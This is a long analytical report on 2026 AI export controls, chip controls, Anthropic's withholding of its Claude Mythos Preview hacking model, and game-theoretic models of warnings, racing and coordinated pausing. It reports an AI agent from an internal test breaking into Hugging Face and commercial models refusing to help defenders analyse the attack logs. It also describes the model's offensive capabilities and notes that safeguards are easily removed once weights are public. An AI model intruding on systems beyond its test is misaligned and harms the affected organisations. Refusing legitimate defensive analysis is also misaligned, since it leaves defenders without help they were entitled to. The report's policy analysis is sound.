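On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. It would add them to the catalogue it already uses to prohibit or restrict technology exports. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to this catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

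The draft would cover a Chinese company that installs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad. It would not cover foreigners who use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already published in papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register certain transfers.

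According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ban would also cover some designs for stacked AI chips.

China's commerce ministry says one aim of its proposed revision to export controls is to prevent misuse, for example of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

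If Chinese companies give away weights but keep their methods in China, the country can gain foreign users who still depend on its developers for the next model. Through the licensing procedure, officials would also learn of sensitive releases in advance and could stop one without ending open release altogether.

The exemptions limit what China can protect. For example, it can no longer control the training method described in DeepSeek's R1 report. Foreign developers can also still train their models on answers from Chinese models. The controls would protect China's lead in a method only if Chinese laboratories published less than they did in 2025.

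### Personal data and shared datasets

Both governments also restrict the movement of data, mainly to protect state secrets and information about their citizens. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred companies from selling or licensing large sets of sensitive personal data to buyers in China and five other countries. The rule covers sets containing the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people, even if the names have been removed. For example, an American hospital group could not license 20,000 anonymous scans to a Chinese company that wanted to train a diagnostic model.

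In China, companies must pass a government security assessment before they export "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public health. Under rules from 2024, they also need an assessment to export ordinary personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000.

These rules do not restrict most of the text that rivals share. The American rule exempts information that is widely available to the public, so a Chinese developer can still download Common Crawl or FineWeb. The rules have more effect in medicine and biology, where the best data is often in restricted databases. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China and the other five countries from using its controlled-access collections.

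China's October draft would apply a similar restriction to models. Without it, a company that could not export a sensitive dataset might export a model trained on it instead. Exporting the model could reveal some of the data, because models can memorise parts of what they train on.

### Evidence on whether the controls work

The United States has far more computing power than China. Epoch AI surveyed large AI computing clusters in 2025 and found about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, and Chinese owners had become secretive. American companies also spend much more than Chinese companies, so they would have a large lead even if anyone could buy any chip.

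Chinese developers' statements are better evidence that the controls limit their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The former Alibaba engineer in AsiaOne's report on distillation also linked the technique's appeal to limited computing power. A founder may exaggerate a shortage to get government help, but these complaints are consistent with how sparingly Chinese companies use compute.

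Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range runs from too few to matter much to enough for several frontier-sized clusters. Chinese companies can also keep using chips they bought legally before each new rule for years, which delays the rule's full effect.

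China has made some progress in replacing American chips. In September 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. American controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at 14 or 16 nanometres (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process). But Huawei's production of AI chips remained limited. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company would make at most 200,000 that year. The limits on chip-making machines and memory probably restrict Chinese production more than any limit on Nvidia's sales does.

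Better evidence would compare China's lag with what it would have been without controls. The falling cost of training allows a rough estimate of the delay. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by three quarters a year, a control that triples a follower's computing costs, as Aschenbrenner guessed the American controls had, delays the follower by nine and a half months. The follower can avoid this delay by tripling its budget.

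A control that stopped China's hardware from improving at all would do more. China would still benefit from better algorithms, but would need four years to get the savings that the leader gets in three, and would fall further behind each year. If BIS keeps raising the level of chip it permits, as it did in January 2026, the disadvantage stops growing.

The measured lag of three to eight months is slightly shorter than the first calculation would predict. Chinese companies also increased their spending, improved their methods and trained on the outputs of American models, so this does not show that the controls failed. With unlimited chips, the lag might have been even shorter. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months, much less than the controls' strongest supporters hoped.

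### A longer lead or a faster break

Supporters of chip controls argue that computing power will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many automated researchers, and a follower cannot make up for that by reading papers. The controls also limit how widely a country can use a model it already has, which matters for cyberattacks and other military work even if the two sides' models are equally good.

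Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have had. Before 2022, a Chinese developer had little reason to use a slower Huawei chip with unfamiliar software when it could buy from Nvidia. In September 2025, China's internet regulator reportedly told large companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. This suggests that Beijing will accept a temporary shortage to build up its own industry. If Beijing succeeds, the United States will lose chip sales to China and its influence over Chinese AI.

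China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal well before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped up that effort. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the October 2023 rules, describes them as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States even as China speeds up its search for substitutes. Whether the bet succeeds depends largely on timing, because chip factories take many years to build and master, while a chip shortage does harm immediately. The committee that advised General Groves in 1945 reasoned in much the same way about atomic secrets. Chip controls therefore appeal most to people who expect the decisive advances in AI soon.

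The controls have also worsened relations. The day after the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and weapons. Other countries have become warier of taking sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that states such as Singapore and India put off commitments to either power, partly because export controls could leave them tied to the wrong supplier.

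Worse relations could cancel the safety benefit of a longer lead. In the 2013 racing model with public capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. A lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5 give a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If controls lengthen the lead to 0.6 but raise enmity to 0.75, the risk is still 20 per cent. Controls make this race safer only if they increase the lead proportionally more than they increase enmity.

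## Withheld models and what a warning reveals, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to restrict who could use a model it had already built, whereas export controls restrict what a rival can build. The company announced that the model was too dangerous to sell. The announcement gave software companies a reason to repair their products, and it also showed competitors what such a model could do.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

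On 7 April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, whose name had leaked in March, and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting.

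Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Google, a competitor. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. All of them were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar, and Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published test results the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Anthropic's previous best model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an attack in the evening and had a working one by morning. Over 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They published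 hashes of some of the withheld details, which will let readers check later that Anthropic had the findings in April.

Outside tests support the claim of a large advance. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed about fifteen benchmarks and also found a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks.

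### How rivals responded and how soon they caught up

On 14 April OpenAI expanded its programme for giving vetted security specialists access to its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described Anthropic's presentation as "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) points out in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that public records cannot show that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. OpenAI's programme had been running since February, and competitors had known about Mythos since the March leak. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a warning in the leaked draft about models that would outpace defenders.

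OpenAI was probably close to the same capability before Anthropic announced anything. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023. A company could hardly plan and train such a model in the few weeks after a rival's announcement. By August, four closed models sold to the public had completed the 32-step attack, and the best succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

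Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The company added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, in more than 15 countries. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, Anthropic replaced the list of invited partners with three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

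Uren (2026) argued prematurely in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. When UK AISI and CAISI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement, it completed the simulated attack that had been Mythos Preview's most striking result, but only once in ten attempts. It was far less reliable than Mythos Preview, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 28.5 for the best American models by July. On 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about half the time.

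### Moonshot releases its weights

Unlike Anthropic, Moonshot released its model publicly, launching Kimi K3 on 16 July and publishing the weights eleven days later. The model's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from using it to develop attacks. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once its weights are public, because users can often undo that training.

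A developer that wants to release its weights could instead try to keep the dangerous skill out of the model, but this looks difficult. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer might have to make its model worse at the programming customers pay for in order to remove much of the ability. Defenders who downloaded the model would also get the weaker version.

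### Whom withholding delays

Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also obstruct defenders. After an AI agent from one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the company finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. ORF Middle East similarly complains that those who draw up approved lists like Glasswing's cannot predict whom attackers will target next.

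*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this complaint. In it, a laboratory has finished an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and has to decide who gets it. Well-equipped attackers, such as state agencies, may steal it, distil it or use a foreign equivalent. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals, have fewer ways to get a substitute. Casual attackers mostly have none, so they gain most from an open release.

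Commey judges each policy by the total good it does, with later years counting for less:

*W* = ∫ exp(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

The integral runs from the moment of decision into the indefinite future. At time *t*, *b* is the benefit people get from the model and *H* is the expected harm. The discount rate, *ρ*, sets how quickly later years count for less. *I* is the one-off loss from irreversible choices, such as publishing the model's weights.

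If the laboratory withholds the model, each group has a constant chance per year, *λ*, of finding a good enough substitute, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. Withholding keeps the capability from the group for a share *ρ*/(*ρ* + *λ*) of the discounted future, so it has less effect on groups that find substitutes faster.

An invented example shows how the answer can change in Commey's simplest version, where harms and benefits are added together. The discount rate is 0.25. Well-equipped attackers would do 10 units of harm a year with the model, and defenders would use it to prevent 8. Casual misuse and the permanence of release would together add 1 unit of harm a year. Defenders would need four years on average to find a substitute (*λ* = 0.25), so withholding denies them the model for half of the discounted future. Leaving aside the well-equipped attackers, release is therefore worth 8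 × ½ − 1 = 3 units a year.

- **Attackers need two years on average** (*λ* = 0.5). Withholding keeps the model from them for a third of the discounted future, so release adds 3.3 units of harm a year. This exceeds the gain of 3, and the laboratory should withhold.
- **Attackers need one year on average** (*λ* = 1). The share falls to a fifth and the added harm to 2 units, so the laboratory should release.

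The threshold is an average wait of about 21 months. In the first case, attackers find substitutes twice as fast as defenders, yet withholding is still the better policy. Commey notes that fast attackers weaken the case for withholding, but that the decision also depends on how much harm each group does or prevents. If casual misuse is bad enough, withholding is better however quickly the professionals find substitutes.

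### Whether a head start is long enough

Project Glasswing resembles a third option in Commey's model, in which selected defenders get the model first and everyone else gets it later. The head start is useful only if those defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders finish at rate *μ* and the exclusive period lasts *τ* years, the probability of this is

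*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Suppose attackers need nine months on average, the middle of Anthropic's forecast for other companies, and the exclusive period lasts six months. Defenders who need three months on average to repair their software have a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time. If they need nine months, the chance is 37 per cent, and even an unlimited exclusive period would raise it only to 50 per cent. Slow repairs therefore waste most of a head start. This is a concern for Glasswing because Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, rather than finding them.

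With Commey's baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders about 1.7 years of exclusive access and then release the weights with safeguards. Releasing them immediately with safeguards is a close second. The baseline values and Commey's two-year limit on exclusive access are illustrative. Commey also tried 2,048 other combinations of values, and permanent restriction was best in 18 per cent of them. That share fell to 8 per cent with narrower ranges and rose to 32 per cent with wider ones. Because these percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, they are not probabilities that restriction is right.

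The model's simplicity also limits it. In the model, groups find substitutes independently, so it cannot represent a leak that reaches everyone on the same day. It also treats every substitute as either good enough or useless, although Kimi K3 could complete only part of an attack. Most importantly, nobody has measured the two speeds that the argument depends on. The lag between closed and open-weight models is a poor guide to either speed, because a spy agency may not wait for an open release and a small hospital may be unable to run an open-weight model.

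A laboratory's interests may also differ from society's. Restricted access brings in subscriptions and keeps customers dependent whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company that releases weights to win users or undercut a competitor may not bear the harm from any misuse that results. Commey therefore treats neither restricting access nor releasing weights as proof of good intentions.

### The two audiences of a warning

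Commey studies what happens when a laboratory withholds an AI model, and Ding studies what happens when it warns people about one. Defenders learn from the warning that they should act, but rivals may also learn that the laboratory is ahead. In the racing models of 2013 and 2023, what each side knows about the other is fixed at the start, whereas in Ding's model the laboratory decides whether to reveal anything.

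The laboratory finds proof of a dangerous capability and either publishes a warning or stays silent. The proof is genuine but does not directly show how advanced the laboratory is. Because advanced projects discover such dangers more often, a rival that sees a warning can infer that the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. The rival then decides whether to bring forward its next big investment. Investing early is worth more if the laboratory is advanced, as long as the rival still has time to catch up.

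In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. By speeding up, it also loses 3, plus another 3 because the warning confirms that the work is dangerous. The rival therefore speeds up only if it thinks the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60 per cent. Of the laboratories that find the danger, 70 per cent are advanced.

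If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 because it has a valuable lead to protect, and a less advanced one loses 1. Either type gains 4 from publishing the warning, partly because repairs make an accident less likely and partly from outside rewards. The laboratory also loses between 0 and 12 by preparing the warning, with all values equally likely.

If the rival always sped up after a warning, advanced laboratories would warn only when their costs were below 1, and other laboratories only when theirs were below 3. Advanced laboratories would then send only 44 per cent of warnings, too few to make speeding up worthwhile. If the rival never sped up, they would send 70 per cent, and the rival would do better to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings, which keeps the advanced laboratories' share at exactly 60 per cent.

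An advanced laboratory now warns if its costs are below 2.2, and a less advanced one if they are below 3.4. If both have costs of 3 and the same evidence of danger, only the less advanced laboratory warns. The public is therefore less likely to hear warnings from the laboratories with the most advanced systems.

### Why paying for warnings can backfire

A government might respond by rewarding laboratories that warn. In Ding's model, a reward produces more warnings, including from advanced laboratories. Warnings then become a stronger sign of progress, so the rival speeds up more often. Fearing this, some advanced laboratories stop warning again, until advanced laboratories' share of the warnings returns to 60 per cent.

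In the example, a warning cuts the probability of an accident by three percentage points, because defenders act on it, and a rival that speeds up adds four. One project in five finds a danger in the first place. Ding's formulas give these results as the reward raises the value of warning from 2 to 6:

| Value of warning to the laboratory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn of a danger they find | 9% | 18% | 27% |
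| Other laboratories that warn of a danger they find | 14% | 28% | 42% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 30% | 61% | 91% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.038 | −0.024 | +0.040 |

Doubling the value from 2 to 4 doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one prompts the rival to speed up, so warnings cause the rival to speed up four times as often. Warnings still reduce the risk, but by about a third less than before. At 6, they do more harm than good. An official who checked only how many warnings were issued, and by whom, would conclude that the policy was working.

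A limited reward makes everyone safer when a laboratory bears little of the damage from an accident, because the laboratory would otherwise warn too rarely. In this example, the safest reward is about 2.5.

Ding proves that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for giving them. The laboratory then benefits only if an accident becomes less likely, so it would not give a warning if it expected the rival's response to cancel the gain. This result doesn't clearly apply to Anthropic's announcement, because Ding counts publicity as an outside reward, and a company that announces the world's best hacking model gets a lot of publicity and attention from large customers.

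### Telling defenders in private

Suppose the laboratory can also warn defenders privately. A private warning reaches fewer of them, so it cuts the probability of an accident by two percentage points instead of three and is worth 3.75 to the laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory now gives up only 0.25 by keeping its warning from the rival. It will go public only if the expected loss from doing so, which is 3 times the chance that the rival speeds up, is at most 0.25.

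That chance falls from 61 to about 8 per cent. About a third of the advanced laboratories that warn do so privately, and the rest go public because the rival has become less likely to react. Among laboratories that find a danger, 31 per cent of the advanced ones and 33 per cent of the others now report it. Accident risk falls by 0.16 percentage points, more than six times the reduction with public warnings alone.

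The result depends on the confidential channel never leaking to the rival. Glasswing would fit this assumption poorly because it had around 50 initial members, including one competitor. Anthropic did report the technical details privately to the companies and volunteers who maintain the software. A small government office that could alert defenders without naming the developer might come closer to the model.

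The Mythos Preview case also differs from Ding's model because Anthropic published test scores along with its warning, so OpenAI did not have to infer Anthropic's progress from the existence of a danger. Ding notes that news of a laboratory's progress would discourage a rival that was too far behind to catch up. To test the theory, researchers would need to know about dangers that laboratories found but did not publish. They would also need the rival's earlier plans to tell whether it had brought anything forward.

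### A rumour about a mathematics problem

A clearer case of a rival changing its plans came in September 2026, though it involved no safety warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. The researchers had been training a new model since 28 August and, impressed by its early results, immediately set it to work on every open prize problem and a few others.

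The system consisted of many copies of the model working in groups. About 100 of them soon solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved copies from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. A group of about 10,000 copies proved that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The group finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI started the first copies.

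The rumour was at least partly wrong. OpenAI later connected it with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI therefore reached a result that it mistakenly believed somebody else already had. Evidently, a rumour can redirect a rival that has the means to act on it, even if the rumour is inaccurate and contains no method. This fits the GPT-3 cases, where DeepMind and Google had the resources but had not seen why such a model was worth building.

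Buckmaster disputes that OpenAI knew so little. According to Scientific American, he alleges that rumours of the pair's method had reached the company. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, adds that the pair had worked for almost a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's own Codex, into which they put all their drafts. OpenAI denies that its researchers or models saw the work before it was public. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If the data did help, OpenAI received more from its rivals than news of a success.

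OpenAI's account is good evidence that the rumour affected when it started on the problems, since the company had little to gain from admitting this. But OpenAI also gave the new model's ability as a reason, and it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later without the rumour. The case is also weak evidence of how much a rumour could speed up the development of a model, because OpenAI could move thousands of copies to a new problem within hours, while training a stronger model takes months and a great deal of hardware.

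Willison compares the episode with computer security, where people who hear that a program has an unknown flaw can now set AI agents to look for it. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, the output from OpenAI's whole mathematics effort would have cost about $15 million. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000. At such prices, even a warning that names a vulnerable program without describing the flaw may help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues withheld even the program's name for many of the flaws that software makers had not yet fixed.

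## Whether restraint can survive diffusion: the models of 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and examines what such coordination would take. It is one of several 2026 papers that model competitors who would all gain by slowing down together.

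### Why publishing everything at once would slow a race

Gan's argument about immediate publication comes from a model of three equally matched laboratories during a takeoff. The takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends a fixed 5 per cent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A laboratory that goes faster reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any one laboratory ruins all three.

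Arriving a month earlier benefits a laboratory in two ways. Its profits start sooner, which is worth 0.25 per cent of everything it stands to gain, and it is more likely to win the commercial prize for leading the industry, which is worth another 2.5 per cent. But its own research creates only a third of the total danger. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay at all three laboratories would cut the total danger by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. (Danger here means the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the takeoff, which is close to the overall probability when it is small.)

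A rule that slowed all three equally would not change who wins the prize, and it would account for all of the danger. A month's delay would then be worth accepting even if it cut the danger by only 0.25 per cent.

Immediate publication has the same effect without a rule, because all three laboratories then arrive together. If one laboratory does more research, it brings the shared arrival date forward by a third as much as if all three did, and adds a third as much danger. Its benefit is now in proportion to its share of the danger, so it makes the same choice the industry would make as a whole.

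| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Immediate publication, or a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row consists of assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share and then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that racing laboratories would pick that share. Only the other two rows are results of the model. Even a research share of 0.06 per cent amounts to a lot of computing after five years, because compute doubles every six months in the model.

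If racing instead carries a 25 per cent risk, publication or a common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent. Spending more on safety is much less effective while the race continues. When all the laboratories raise their safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, they also speed up, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent. A common rule with the same safety share reduces it to 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety without limiting speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

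### Late, partial and one-sided publication

Real publication is slower and less complete than this. Gan discusses these differences only qualitatively, but the model's formula for the prize gives an idea of how much a delay matters. A head start of *m* months multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by exp(0.075*m*). If laboratories publish after six months, one of them could have a six-month head start and a 44 per cent chance of the prize against two level rivals. With a one-month delay its chance is 35 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent it would have with no head start.

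A short delay therefore seems harmless, as long as a month's lead is worth as little as it is in the model. If self-improving AI systems made a month's lead as valuable as a year's lead is in the model, a one-month delay would give the leader a 55 per cent chance, and racing would be worthwhile again.

Partial publication also restores the incentive, because a laboratory can get ahead with the research it keeps private. It would probably withhold whatever gave it the largest advantage.

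Gan does not model a laboratory that publishes alone, but the same reasoning suggests that it would have good reason to slow down, because it could no longer get ahead by hurrying. Its rivals would still have private leads to race for, and could also use its findings. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves little even if it shares nothing with them. In the model, if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

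Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom this model leaves out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign country that is six months behind and keeps racing. If the leading country's laboratories slowed to the 0.06 per cent pace, the foreign country would overtake them after about 14 months. Publication could make companies in one country more careful but also cause that country to lose its lead.

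### Firms that can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two equally matched firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Advancing the technology may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk usually grows as the technology improves. A firm that stops keeps earning from the technology it has already built, and the risk ends once both have stopped.

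Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the point where it would no longer gain by continuing against a rival that had stopped. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too, so it can stop first without being left behind.

The point at which firms choose to stop may still be very dangerous. In an invented example, development makes a firm's profits grow at a rate of 50 per cent a year, whatever its rival does. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 5 per cent a year and doubles every year. After 3.3 years it reaches 50 per cent a year, which cancels out the gain from continuing, and both firms stop. The chance that a disaster has happened by then is 48 per cent.

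The outcome in this example arises because the firms count only their own losses from a disaster. Competition is not the cause, since a monopolist with the same profits would stop at the same moment. In other versions of the model, competing firms take the technology further than a monopolist would.

### Slow news and distrust

If one firm stops and its rival doesn't find out right away, the first firm falls behind while the danger continues, because the rival is still racing. If the delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster strikes.

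Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a technology so dangerous that racing brings disaster within a year on average. (Their unit of time is arbitrary; this report uses a year.) For every $1 of current annual profit, racing forever is worth about $1.20 to a firm and stopping together is worth $10. Stopping first is worth $0.70 if the rival never notices, and $4.70 if the rival takes a year on average to notice. In this example, the firms can be trapped in an endless race only if news that one has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other.

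That leaves inspectors plenty of time, although less patient firms would need faster detection. Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, so both may delay stopping for a while. The average time they spend beyond the safe stopping point falls roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If news takes two years on average and the other numbers stay the same, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is reasonable:

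- **Below 9 per cent:** the firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between 9 and 17 per cent:** two reasonable firms may stop together immediately, or they may race forever.
- **Above 17 per cent:** a firm may be willing to stop first. If each puts the chance at 50 per cent, two reasonable firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 per cent.

So little trust is enough only because racing is nearly worthless in this example. The 4 per cent also applies only if both firms really are reasonable, since a single fanatic would cause the disaster alone.

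A modest improvement in monitoring could do more harm than none, because faster news can make distrustful firms less likely to stop. A firm that expects to find out soon whether its rival has stopped is tempted to keep going until it knows. If each firm sees an 8 per cent chance that the other is reasonable, they can still agree to stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for confirmation is more attractive and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, a firm can risk stopping first because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

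These results depend on a stop being permanent and ending the danger. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, a firm has less reason to stop. If that danger is severe but no longer growing, the firm has no reason to stop. If firms can start again, the threat of a new race might lead them to stop earlier, or to keep racing past the old limit.

### Safe speeds and hidden models

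*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research and institutions advance at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. There is danger only while the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms can race at top speed or advance together at the same rate as safety, which is called pacing.

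Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at full speed, and *β* the rate at which its rival's full-speed development reduces them. Safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed. If the danger is constant whenever the firms' development is ahead of safety, two thresholds determine what the firms do.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, so pacing cannot last.
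- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, slowing down pays even for a firm whose rival keeps racing. Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Between the two thresholds, each firm prefers to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are equilibria. Suppose development adds 40 per cent a year to a firm's profits, its rival's development takes away 30 per cent, and safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development. The thresholds are then 5 and 20 per cent a year. If safety research moves at four-fifths of that speed, they fall to 2 and 8 per cent. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less by slowing to match it.

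In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing, but only if each finds out quickly when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during that time, and it keeps the lead even if its rival then starts to race.

With the first set of numbers above and future profits discounted at 20 per cent a year, their formula gives a maximum delay for pacing to last of about 28 months if the danger is 10 per cent a year, but only five months if it is 6 per cent. If the danger is below the lower threshold, pacing cannot last, however short the delay. Above the upper threshold, it can last however long models stay hidden, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret.

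Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before selected outsiders did, but development begins long before staff can use a model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, inside the companies could reveal progress sooner. Their theoretical model may understate the need for this, because it assumes that an AI model can do no harm before release, whereas the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an internal test.

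### Why information helps here but could hurt in the 2013 model

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race, teams could be more dangerous when they knew each other's capabilities. But in the 2026 models, firms usually find it easier to slow down when they can observe each other. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the 2013 model is static. In their own model, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, a rival can respond to what it sees.

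The two sets of models also concern different information. In the 2013 model, the danger came from learning how capable a rival was. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* already know that they are level, and each needs to know whether the other has stopped. Telling rivals whether a laboratory is keeping to an agreed limit could therefore be safer than telling them how capable its AI systems are.

Information about a laboratory's compliance is difficult to separate in practice from information about its capabilities, since an inspector who checks its training runs will learn a lot about what it can do. Inspectors could address this by reporting only whether the laboratory has complied. But in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* firms detect cheating by watching each other's capabilities, so some agreements may require the more sensitive information.

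### How a six-month lag becomes a year

None of these firms learns from its rival's research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower does. If *L* is the leader's capability and *F* the follower's, the follower advances at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *a* + *δ*(*L* − *F*)

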